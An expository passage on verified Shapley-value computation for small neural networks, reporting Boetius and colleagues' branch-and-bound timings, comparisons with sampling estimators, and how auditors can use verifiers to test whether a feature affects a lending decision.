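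This procedure is called branch and bound. If the algorithm has decided whether to include each of s features, and has included r of them, the weight of the branch is 1/((s + 1) · C(s, r)). The algorithm saves work whenever it can settle a whole branch at once, as it did with all the coalitions containing x2. For a linear model, with a suitable form of bound propagation, it finishes without splitting. In the worst case, it has to examine every coalition separately.

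Boetius and colleagues tested the method on ten inputs from each dataset, with 100 background rows and a limit of 600 seconds. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means the bounds put every Shapley value within 10% of the output being explained, and a dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

| Dataset | Features | Neurons in hidden layers | Listing all coalitions | Within 10% | Exact |
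|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | – | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | – | 127 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | – | 37 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | 49 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | – | 269 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | 13 s | – |

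The method gave exact values for up to 25 features and useful bounds for up to 60. Most of the networks were very small, but size alone does not determine the running time. On the mushroom data, the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, with up to 32,768 neurons in the hidden layer. But on a lung cancer dataset with 56 features, the method could not find tight bounds for a network with two hidden layers of four neurons. The difficulty depends on how irregularly the output changes between coalitions of features. Users can often recognise a hard case early, because wide initial bounds correlate strongly with a long running time.

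Boetius and colleagues also explained an image classifier by dividing a handwritten digit into 64 patches, which gives 2^64 coalitions. Their method computed the exact values in 34 seconds by proving that the output was the same for large groups of coalitions. This was probably an easy case. Missing patches were replaced with zeros, and much of an MNIST image is already black, so removing black patches changes nothing. The calculation also used a single reference image instead of averaging over real images.

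The exact values let researchers check sampling methods on networks with more features than before. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as earlier tests on smaller problems had suggested. The accuracy of another estimator, TreeMSR, varied greatly between datasets.

On the mushroom, credit default and car data, neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR matched the accuracy of the verified bounds before running out of memory. But the memory limit depends partly on the software, since a sampling program can process coalitions in batches and keep only running totals. On the mushroom data, one run of KernelSHAP at the largest sample size took about 3.5 seconds, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds. Boetius and colleagues repeated the run 100 times to measure its variability, which took 346 seconds. Goldwasser and Hooker describe formulas that estimate the variance without repeated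 runs, so sampling remains much faster when a moderate error is acceptable.

Verified bounds are more useful when the analyst needs certainty. If the lower bound is positive, so is the Shapley value, and if one feature's lower bound exceeds another's upper bound, the first feature certainly has the larger value. But an auditor can't conclude from even an exact Shapley value of zero that a feature never affects the output, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

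An auditor can use a verifier to check directly whether x1 can ever change a lender's decision. She can give it two copies of the network that receive the same inputs except for x1, and ask it to prove that their decisions always match. If the lender had hidden a password in scrambled form, the verifier might never finish, but a sound verifier would not return a false proof.
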